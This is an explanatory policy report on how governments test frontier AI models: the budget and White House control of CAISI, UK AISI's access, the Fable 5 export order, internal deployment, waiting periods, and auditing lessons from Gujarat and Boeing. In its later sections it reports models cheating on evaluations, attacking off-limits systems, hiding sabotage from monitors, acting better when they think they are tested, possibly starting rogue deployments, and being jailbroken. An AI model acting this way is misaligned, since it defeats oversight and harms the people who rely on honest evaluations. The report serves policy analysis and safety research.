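A government needs its own engineers and has to let them report what they find if it doesn't want to depend on what developers choose to look for and disclose. The United States has fallen short on both. The UK has a much stronger testing body, but it has no legal right to see a model. The EU's AI Office has that right but does not routinely test models before release.

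### Budgets, staff and computing

Congress gave CAISI $10 million in its last budget, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of the House asked for more. The money came out of $55 million for AI research at CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) puts CAISI's budget at $11 million, and Sexton puts it at $15 million. UK AISI has roughly $80 million a year, about eight times as much as CAISI, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

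If a technical employee costs $250,000 a year including benefits and office space, $10 million pays for 40 people and leaves nothing for computers. $80 million would pay for 320.

The US government can bring more expertise to a test than CAISI's budget pays for. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes a group called TRAINS, through which experts from the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health join CAISI's work on national security risks. But these experts have other jobs, and their own agencies decide how much time they can spare.

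NIST had lost about 420 employees by May 2025 through voluntary departures and cuts to probationary staff, according to its *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2025). Probationary employees are mostly recent hires, so such cuts tend to fall on new fields such as AI testing.

CAISI may get some of its computing power from the companies it tests. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised the government "a significant compute allocation" for testing and research, and technical staff to work with its evaluators. A small office could do much more with this help, but it would then need the developer's goodwill to run a large test. If the tests run on Anthropic's machines, the company might also learn which questions the government is asking.

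The EU's AI Office can appoint outside experts, so it can use its powers without a large laboratory. But it still needs enough engineers of its own to notice when a contractor has run a poor test.

### How many auditors a government needs

Stein and colleagues based their estimate of hundreds of public staff on the American regulators in their Oxford study. They counted each regulator's auditing staff, then scaled the number to the American AI industry, which was worth an estimated $25 billion in 2024.

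| Audit regime | Actual auditing staff | Staff scaled to the AI industry |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 40 | 1,250 to 2,000 |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600 to 900 |
| Power-grid cybersecurity | Under 30 | 250 to 400 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100 to 200 |
| Financial securities | 30 | Under 30 |
| Radio devices | Under 30 | Under 30 |
| Company accounts | Under 30 | Under 30 |

The aviation figure shrinks because the team treats AI as between a third and a half the size of that industry. The nuclear figure grows more than thirtyfold because so little money goes into nuclear cybersecurity. The team then reasoned that if AI is as dangerous as the more critical industries, and is dominated by as few companies, its public auditor should be roughly as well staffed as theirs. In aviation and medical devices, 70% to 90% of the auditors are technical specialists.

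Stein and colleagues call this a first, simplistic estimate, and they concede that an industry's revenue doesn't necessarily determine how many audits it needs. If AI revenue quadrupled to $100 billion, the estimated number of auditors would also quadruple, even if the same few companies released the same number of models. The estimate is also based on existing regulators' staff numbers, although some of those regulators may be understaffed. Estimates based on the four most critical regimes range from 100 to 2,000, so "hundreds" is a judgment about where in that range AI belongs.

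Estimating staff from the workload gives a similar number. The team assumes that testing one model for a single threat may take up to a dozen auditors. Testing a model for four threats (hacking, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control) could therefore take 48 people, and testing five such models at once could take 240. If the models arrived one at a time, 48 might be enough.

The administration has asked Congress to raise CAISI's budget to $28 million for fiscal 2027, which would pay for 112 people at $250,000 each. That would be a big improvement, but NIST says the increase is meant to speed up innovation, spread American AI abroad and achieve "marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) lists five focus areas for CAISI, and two of them are about increasing the use of American AI. Another is the secure deployment of American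 AI, which would cover testing it for dangers. An office that both promotes American AI and tests it has a reason to hope that its tests find nothing wrong.

### White House control of the American tester

During 2026 the White House took more control of CAISI, and the public saw less of its work.

- In April, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became CAISI's director. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* links his removal partly to the administration's antipathy towards Anthropic. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since doubled as acting director.
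- At about the same time, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage CAISI. They were Michael Kratsios, who directs science and technology policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.
- In May, the Commerce Department took down the part of its website that described CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.
- In June, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies put Trump's executive order on AI testing into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.
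- In August, the administration finished the voluntary testing framework that CBS News found still unpublished in September.
- In October, the White House planned to have three senior CAISI officials report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information.
- In November, two former officials said CAISI staff had recently received a request to report informally to a White House office. CAISI had not resumed publishing.

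Several of these accounts rely on unnamed officials, and it isn't clear how formal the new reporting line is. But anyone can check that CAISI has stopped publishing reports and has no permanent director. The turnover will probably make recruitment harder, whatever Congress does about the budget, because few engineers would leave a developer for a job that could end after four days, even if they might accept a lower salary to run a government laboratory.

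As long as CAISI publishes nothing, outsiders would have no way to tell if someone had altered a finding, though a reporting line to the White House doesn't prove that anyone has.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican like the president, has also objected to the secrecy. In his *CAISI Letter* (2026), he asked Kratsios and Cairncross to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He pointed out that its public reports had exposed security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which helped American businesses avoid them. The pause also deprived the administration of reports that served its own aim of beating China.

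Under the executive order, the director of the NSA helps the Treasury and the federal cybersecurity agency develop the secret hacking benchmark, and also decides which models reach its threshold. Mingyan Liu objects in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that outside experts have no way to catch an error. If the benchmark covered attacks on office networks but not on the machinery that runs a water plant, a model that was good only at attacking water plants would score low. The NSA director, one of the officials who had approved the benchmark, would then decide whether that score was reassuring.

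Liu wants federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the evaluation standards, while government agencies keep the final decision. But the Defense Department would choose the centres, and the NSA is part of that department, so the centres would be more independent of Anthropic than of the NSA.

### The order against Fable 5

The order that took Anthropic's Fable 5 offline in June did not come from the new testing process. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. On 12 June, the company received a letter from Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, even one of its own employees in the United States.

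Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It couldn't check its users' nationality in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern.

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which lets it privately tell one company that it needs a licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations allows the department to demand a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that something will reach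 military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that Lutnick cited that risk in the letter.

Lawyers doubted that these grounds were enough. The rule on military intelligence applies to particular countries, but Lutnick applied it to every foreigner. It is also unclear whether using a model counts as an export. A Fable 5 user types a question and gets an answer, but never receives the model's weights or source code. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department had advised companies that remote use of software was not an export if it transferred no technology or source code. Congress was considering a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought the existing law didn't cover it.

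Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the possible defence that access to a model might eventually give away the technology through distillation. A foreign laboratory could send the model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers. The essay finds this unconvincing because the regulations don't treat potential access as a release of technology. The rule on releases to foreigners inside the United States also excludes the machine-readable form of a program, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the directive.

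The technical case for removing Fable 5 also looked weak, at least on the evidence Anthropic published. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make the model identify software flaws despite its safeguards, and in one case it wrote code to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic repeated the work with other models, several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. Still, if the result is right, attackers could get the same help from other models after Fable 5 was removed.

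The government's concern was more reasonable for Mythos 5. Anthropic says the model finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Mayer Brown accepts that the fear of foreign intelligence services using it had a factual basis. Restricting Mythos 5 in China and Russia would have been much easier to defend than a worldwide order covering both models.

On 26 June, Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5. He withdrew the licence requirement altogether on 30 June, in a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then, Anthropic had worked with the government on a new classifier, which Anthropic said blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also interrupted harmless coding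 work more often.

Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". This is an odd conclusion for the government's tester to reach about safeguards whose failure had apparently prompted the order. The public knows of it only from Anthropic, the company being tested, because CAISI had stopped publishing.

Four House members from both parties had asked Lutnick on 18 June for the evidence and criteria behind his decision. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter from Rep. Liccardo's office, they also asked whether the department had followed the statute's requirements to consult other agencies and notify the public, and whether it had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, answered part of this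 at a hearing in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said there had been no interagency review and the law didn't require one. He said the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks", but when a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI.

Kessler also told the hearing that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process. That makes the process less voluntary than the executive order suggests. On 26 June, OpenAI released its next models to a small group of partners first because the government had asked it to. The request had no legal force, but it came two weeks after a competitor lost its best models in one evening.

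### Reasons for secrecy and central direction

A secret benchmark has practical advantages. Developers can't train their models on questions they haven't seen, or tune them to score just below a threshold they don't know. Foreign governments can't use it to learn which attacks worry the United States most. Even Budd, who wanted more publication, praised the NSA's expertise and warned about foreign theft of American technology.

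These reasons apply to the questions and perhaps the threshold, but they are much less convincing for the rest of the framework. The government could, without helping a hostile state, publish how long a test normally lasts, who sees the results and how a company can dispute them. It could also publish a general verdict and keep the method secret. UK AISI has published findings about very dangerous hacking abilities without releasing instructions for an attack.

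The White House also has a reasonable case for coordination. An official told The Information that problems working with the Commerce Department had shown that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to the White House's decisions on AI, Reuters reported. The Fable 5 affair supports this. Anthropic said it had spent weeks testing the safeguards with the government before release, yet the officials who received Amazon's warning had taken no part in those tests, according to Sexton. If the people who understood the safeguards had been involved in the decision, they might have recommended a repair instead of a shutdown.

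ABC News reports another argument, that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. Kessler defended acting case by case, telling Congress that he didn't think more regulation meant more national security. An agency can send a letter faster than it can write a rule, which matters if a dangerous model is already on sale.

None of this requires the White House to control the testers' conclusions. CAISI could brief Kratsios and Cairncross every day and still have a director who decides what the results mean and when to publish them. Central direction is useful in deciding how to respond to a finding but harder to justify in reaching one, especially when the president has praised or attacked the company that made the model.

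### What Britain's institute can and cannot do

UK AISI has evaluated more than 30 frontier models and publishes many of its methods, according to CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations. It was the only tester outside the United States with access to Claude Mythos in April, and it published its evaluation within a week. Herbie Bradley, who helped set it up, credits early political support, funding, freedom to operate and its ability to attract very good staff, some of them from Google DeepMind. The CEPA article's author held a Google fellowship, and UK AISI tests Google's models, but the published evaluations support the article's favourable view.

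UK AISI has no statutory mandate, so ministers could reorganise it or stop its publications, much as the White House did with CAISI. The two bodies differ because ministers have chosen not to do this. A future government courting an American developer's investment might choose differently, and it wouldn't need a vote in Parliament.

UK AISI's access to models is just as insecure. Before October, the Trump administration asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to give UK AISI new models before release. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), citing the Telegraph, reported on 12 October that the administration had reversed the request. A month later, UK AISI had its four days with GPT-6.2 Astra before the model's release. Bradley had called the institute's partnership with the US government "very robust", but it depended on a US decision in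 which Britain had no vote.

A British law could give UK AISI a right to test any frontier model before it goes on sale in the UK. A developer that wanted to sell there could then no longer refuse, but the US government might still block the test. Under the theory behind the Fable 5 order, letting a British official use an American model is an export that can require a licence. A developer unable to comply with both laws could keep its new model out of Britain. UK AISI would then be unable to test the model, and British hospitals would still be exposed to attackers using it from elsewhere.

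### What money would fix and what needs a law

| Weakness | Would more money help? | What a law could do |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI has too few engineers and computers | Yes | Guarantee funding for several years, or charge developers a fee |
| Tests last only a few days | Partly, since more staff can do more at once | Set a minimum period of access |
| CAISI doesn't publish its results | No | Require a public summary, with a secret annex |
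| The White House can replace CAISI's director at will | No | Set a fixed term and grounds for dismissal |
| The NSA's director helps set the threshold and applies it | No | Require an outside assessor |
| UK AISI has no right of access | No | Create one, at least for models sold in the UK |
| Officials can suspend a model by private letter | No | Limit that power and require reasons |

Funding is the easier problem to solve. The Institute for Progress (IFP) compares the cost of a capable CAISI to that of one F-35A fighter jet. Congress could raise the appropriation, and the administration could move money from elsewhere in NIST or the Commerce Department without a new law. Congress could also set up a foundation to help NIST recruit and work with industry, though donations from developers would bring back the conflict of interest that public testing is supposed to avoid. The export-control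 bureau has asked for $301 million for enforcement, up from $122 million. Its controls cover far more than AI, but if it gets that amount, the government would spend over ten times as much on enforcing export restrictions as on finding out which models are dangerous.

More money could make the political problem slightly worse. A bigger CAISI that still reported to the White House and still published nothing would give officials better information, but it would also make a politically motivated decision look better supported by science. Politicians could also punish an unwelcome finding by cutting the annual appropriation. Stein and colleagues suggest funding public testers with a mix of public money and industry fees. A fee fixed by statute would be harder to cut in retaliation.

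The protections in the right-hand column vary in strength. A duty to publish is fairly robust because a missing report is easy to notice. A fixed term is less secure because presidents have often fought limits on their power to dismiss officials. The hardest pressure to prevent by law is an informal request to a company that fears what the government might do if it refuses. Congress could make such a request less threatening by limiting the export powers behind it, but it would have to preserve the only means the United States has used to pull a dangerous model off the market.

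## Whether outside testing can keep pace with development

Even a well-funded tester with a legal right of access can examine only the version of a model that exists when the test begins. Developers keep changing their models, and they often use a version internally or sell it before any outsider finishes testing it.

### How a result goes out of date

Each checkpoint in a training run may have abilities that the previous one lacked, and outside testers don't always get the final one. In February 2025, METR received a checkpoint of GPT-4.5 that was older than the version OpenAI released a week later.

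Employees may start using a model before its training ends. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff used Mythos widely during the later stages of its development. A model may already have written code that the company relies on by the time a tester receives the finished version.

The changes continue after release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The change log in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows that by 29 September the company had added two related models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, along with "dots", which are always-on agents that run on Astra. A test of how Astra answers questions would reveal little about an agent that works unattended all day.

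Reviewers of documents have the same difficulty. Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 is dated 11 February 2026. The company sent METR a revised version on 3 March, during the review, so METR (2026) published two reviews on 12 March, one for each version.

The last two models OpenAI released before the autumn show how much can change between versions. METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, and GPT-6 Astra came out ten weeks later. Sol had failed every attempt to break into UK AISI's hardened network, while Astra succeeded on every run that finished. OpenAI also gave both models extremely hard hacking problems and checked whether they would attack off-limits parts of the test system instead. Sol did so in 55.4% of cases and Astra in none. Yet in UK AISI's simulations, Astra made more unauthorised attacks than two earlier OpenAI models did. A tester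 who had only Sol's results could not have predicted whether Astra would behave better or worse.

Old test results are still somewhat useful, because abilities tend to follow trends. When METR (2026) could not get a reliable measurement of Sol, it relied partly on the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far beyond existing ones. But people most need a warning about models that depart from the trend, and the trend is least useful for predicting those.

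### How long outsiders have had

Companies and evaluators don't consistently publish how long a test lasted. The known cases vary a lot.

| Model | Outside tester | Access before release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | One week, with an earlier checkpoint |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Four weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI and Apollo Research | Less than a week |
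| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | UK AISI | Length unknown; could not verify the final safeguards |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | Length unknown; had the final checkpoint |
| Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | UK AISI | None |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | UK AISI | Four days |

Among tests of known length, only the one of GPT-5 reached the EU code's usual minimum of 20 business days. Even for that test, METR wrote that developers should ideally run such evaluations before or during training. These tests are too few, and the testers too different, to show whether testers are getting more or less time.

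A tight schedule can leave outside testing unfinished, as happened with GPT-5.5. UK AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak, one that works across many requests, in six hours. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own external red-teaming confirmed the fix. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* points out that UK AISI could not properly test the final configuration. UK AISI's published result therefore describes safeguards that OpenAI changed after the test.

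UK AISI tested Mythos 5 but had no access to Mythos 5.1 before its release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. This may be because the US government was asking developers at around that time to keep new models from the institute. In Anthropic's own simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, down from roughly 80% with Mythos 5. The institute had discovered this behaviour, but it could not check the improvement before customers got the model.

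Outsiders can test a model after release, though its safety protections can make it harder to measure. When Fable 5 came out in June, its classifiers refused some of the testers' prompts and sent others to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems* in the DeepLearning.AI newsletter. Some evaluators withheld their private test questions because Anthropic would keep every prompt for 30 days.

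### Use inside the company

A test before public release comes too late for internal use, and it usually examines a different system from the one employees use. Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that customers get a model that refuses harmful requests and has limited permissions, while employees may use a "helpful-only" version that may be able to read the company's private code, start training runs or direct other models. Showing that the public version won't help a criminal therefore reveals very little about what the internal version might do with those powers.

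Outsiders also get fewer clues about systems a company uses only internally. Customers complain in public when a product goes wrong, and researchers probe it, but nobody outside the company sees an internal tool fail. An internal tool has no launch date, so engineers can change it at any time and there is no obvious moment to test it.

On 29 September 2026, Alan Chan and Sam Manning of GovAI, a think tank, warned reporters in Washington about the models AI companies use internally. *"We can't trust them completely"* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Chan as saying that these models "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". He also thought that the evaluations companies publish might not reflect how they had actually used the models.

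Chan did not cite a specific case, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged that their models lacked the public versions' safeguards when the models hacked other companies. This supports his warning only in part, because the models were taking hacking tests, and testers have good reason to switch safeguards off to find out what a model can do. The incidents are better evidence of poor containment than of careless everyday use. In June, METR had credited OpenAI with extensive monitoring of its internal models.

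OpenAI's later changes suggest that the monitoring had not been enough. For Astra, OpenAI introduced alignment tests that could block internal use, and it restricted use of the model for a period before most staff could use it as a coding agent. It also began monitoring every task in which Astra uses tools, and paused work that did not comply. These measures address much of Chan's criticism for one model at one company, but OpenAI designed the tests and judged the results itself.

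*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the briefing, warns that AI could soon speed up its own development so much that years of progress take months. The co-authors include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. They cite Anthropic's estimate that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Because developers use such systems internally first, a company could automate much of its research without outsiders noticing. The paper asks policymakers to consider requiring independent evaluation before internal use, so that outside testing would start much earlier than if it began at release.

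METR has come closest to keeping pace with development, in its study of four developers' internal agents. The main conclusion, given in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), is that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which they would run without human knowledge. But the study covered only 16 February to 16 March, and METR published it in May. Its second exercise covered August to October, so neither exercise covered July, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

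### What a wait would cost

Developers could be required to wait until outside testers finish, and the length of that wait can be roughly converted into capability progress. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and in September 2026 it estimated that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate, a 30-day wait, the maximum under the federal order, equals about 1.2 points of progress (14 × 30/365). A 90-day wait, the upper end of Amodei's proposal, equals about 3.5 points.

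In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, 5 points above the previous record, held by GPT-6 Astra. At the average rate, a 5-point gain takes about 130 days, so even the longer wait would delay less progress than that single jump. The added delay is smaller still if outside testers already get some time with a model. Giving UK AISI 30 days with GPT-6.2 Astra instead of four would have added 26 days, equal to one point at the average rate.

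Recent progress has been faster than the average, however. Fable 5.2 came out 67 days after GPT-6 Astra and scored 5 points higher, a rate of about 27 points a year. Two releases don't establish a new trend, but they show how much the estimate depends on which releases are compared. Automation could raise the rate much further. Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half if AI took over all AI research, past returns to research continued and no other bottleneck emerged.

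| Length of wait | At 14 points a year | At 27 points a year | At 140 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.2 | 2.2 | 11.5 |
| 60 days | 2.3 | 4.4 | 23.0 |
| 90 days | 3.5 | 6.7 | 34.5 |

Faster progress means more is lost by waiting for outside tests, but it also makes those tests more useful, because each new model differs more from the last one tested. The figures in the right-hand column are therefore as much a reason to test as a reason to avoid delay.

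The calculation also depends on everyone waiting. Epoch reported on 17 November, eight days after Fable 5.2's release, that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it, although on the average trend Anthropic's 5-point lead should have lasted more than four months. If Anthropic alone had held its model back for 30 days, OpenAI would have been selling an equally capable one for about three weeks of that time. A company can't safely assume that its lead will outlast a test, so a long wait would probably have to bind all its main rivals, but an American law could not easily stop a Chinese developer from continuing.

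How much outside testing slows development also depends on which work has to wait. If a developer can train its next model while outsiders test the current one, a 30-day wait makes every release a month late, but the delays don't add up. They do if the developer can't use the new model to build its successor until testing ends. If each generation takes 120 days and is followed by a 90-day wait with no progress, the cycle grows to 210 days and progress falls from 14 points a year to eight. The real loss would be smaller, because staff would keep working with older models. People who want AI to develop more slowly would see this loss as the purpose of the rule.

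Index points also don't measure harm or benefit. A gain of 1.2 points might include the ability to break into a hardened network, or no dangerous ability. The calculation leaves out the attacks a longer test might prevent and the good customers could have done with the model during that test.

### Ways to keep up

Evaluators who work inside a company can start before a model is finished and see how employees use it. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Inside access also helps evaluators judge whether a later model that misbehaves less often has improved or has learned to avoid detection. METR raised this problem after testing Sol, and thinks traditional testing before release can't settle it because doing so requires deep access to the company's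 internal systems.

Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, calls embedding "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, also worries that evaluators will make friends with the staff. But he thinks auditors need access to people more than to documents, and it is hard to talk with staff without some risk of befriending them. Embedding may also affect test results. Transluce found that models tended to answer more cautiously when they inferred that the user worked for an AI company. The effect was small on average, but an evaluator with an employee's account could see slightly better behaviour than the public does.

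For now, embedding favours independent evaluators because they are the ones companies have invited. A law could change that, and the precedents Chan and colleagues cite, the American nuclear regulator and the federal supervisor of national banks, are both public bodies.

Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks. They want continuous automated checks on the parts that change fastest, and audit findings that expire when their assumptions no longer hold. Outsiders can run some checks on the public service, but only the developer sees all the traffic and the internal use. Company safety teams are therefore better placed to do the monitoring, with outsiders testing whether it works.

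That outside check is becoming more important because the monitors depend partly on reading a model's chain of thought. When OpenAI told its models to write their reasoning in particular ways, such as avoiding certain words, Astra complied 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1%, among chains of similar, moderate length. When OpenAI instructed Astra to commit sabotage and hide it, the model sometimes kept the company's monitoring system from giving the incident the top priority, the level that alerts the security team. A more sensitive monitor that saw the model's actions as well as its reasoning caught almost every attempt. Monitoring also tends to find problems after they begin. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that sampling ordinary use doesn't let testers anticipate new problems.

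Another approach is to test a model whenever its abilities change enough, which saves effort on minor updates. In one case, OpenAI slowed Astra's launch to add safety testing after it decided that the model might reach the company's Critical threshold for hacking, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). But OpenAI had set the threshold and made the measurement itself. Kwon and Casper note that the EU code also leaves developers to decide which changes are material.

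A trigger also needs a trustworthy measurement, which saturated tests can't provide. Even a harder test can fail, as METR's did with Sol. That test estimates the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete half the time. Sol cheated so often that the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 if it counted cheating as success. If a law had required an outside test at 100 hours, the same data could have justified either requiring the test or not. Triggers therefore work better with a regulator that has its own engineers, who can set the threshold and challenge the developer's reading of the results. In case a trigger is missed, Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers report benchmark scores at every major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner.

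A fixed waiting period is the easiest rule to enforce, because a regulator only has to check dates. It helps slow testers most, and these are usually public bodies. Going by UK AISI's own tiers, 30 days would cover automated tests and some manual follow-up, but not the several weeks of expert red-teaming that a large jump in ability requires. The wait would achieve less if the developer kept changing the model during it, and a rule that counted back from public release would not delay internal use.

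A staged release is a milder form of waiting period. OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 to a limited group and continued testing its safeguards during that preview, according to the system card that Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-5.6*. Lawmakers could also require a wait only after a large gain in ability and let minor updates go straight to customers. That would save time, but somebody would have to decide what counted as a large gain, and Chan and colleagues warn that badly designed controls could let a government slow every company except a favoured one.

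## What other industries show about who should test

Other industries have already tried most of the arrangements proposed for AI. Stein and colleagues compared who does the auditing in nine industries, but not which arrangement works. The five cases here offer more evidence on that question because in each one somebody later reviewed the testers' work. In four, the review was an inquiry, an inspection or a court case after something had gone wrong, so nobody can be sure that different rules would have prevented the harm. The other case is a randomized experiment, which provides the best evidence available on how to choose and pay an outside tester.

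### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to have an outside auditor measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile mill, the most common kind of factory, cost around 40,000. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

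Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They randomly put about half of 473 plants under new rules for two years and left the rest under the old ones. Under the new rules:

- The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
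- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to measure 20% of the readings again, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the others earned 40,000 or 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also took measurements at a sample of plants under the old rules. Auditors there had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. The auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' particle readings fell just below the limit, where a plant would pass without its readings looking suspiciously low.

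The new rules cut false passes by about 80%, to roughly one reading in 20. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more honestly at the plants the researchers had assigned to them, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors. This weakens the argument that the good reputations of today's AI evaluators make up for developers choosing them.

The plants also cut their emissions by 28%, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the research network behind the study. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is probably because honest reports changed a plant's behaviour only when it expected to be penalised. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its power more than 70% of the time when the plant exceeded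 the limit more than tenfold, but less than 10% of the time when it was only slightly over.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but they had not randomized its timing. They think the parts depend on each other, because a plant can bribe even an auditor it didn't choose if nobody repeats the measurements, and auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency if plants choose them, even when somebody repeats a few measurements. They also warn that the benefits might fade over time, for instance if the colleges began to collude with the auditors. Gujarat was convinced enough to adopt random assignment across the state in 2015, using software that matches auditors to plants without input from officials or auditors.

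### Boeing staff who worked for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some employees of aircraft manufacturers check designs on its behalf. At Boeing, these "authorized representatives" remained on the company's payroll. By 2016 the FAA had delegated 87% of the 737 MAX's certification, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. The delegated work included plans that covered MCAS, software that could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. Faulty readings set it off on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

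Boeing had evidence of the danger years earlier. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly. Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. The test pilot called the result "catastrophic". Four of the authorized representatives knew about the session, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA, and no rule required Boeing to report it.

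In 2013, Boeing employees decided to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a new function might require more certification work and pilot training. One of the representatives agreed to this. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

The FAA made its own mistakes. At a technical meeting in 2012, Boeing showed officials 482 slides, only two lines of which mentioned MCAS, according to Insurance Journal (2020). In March 2016, Boeing's managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power at low speeds. Within hours, FAA officials who didn't know about the redesign agreed to let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. FAA managers had also overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour, for example on lightning protection for another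 aircraft, the 787. Yet the Department of Transportation's inspector general's office concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. The FAA hadn't fully understood Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

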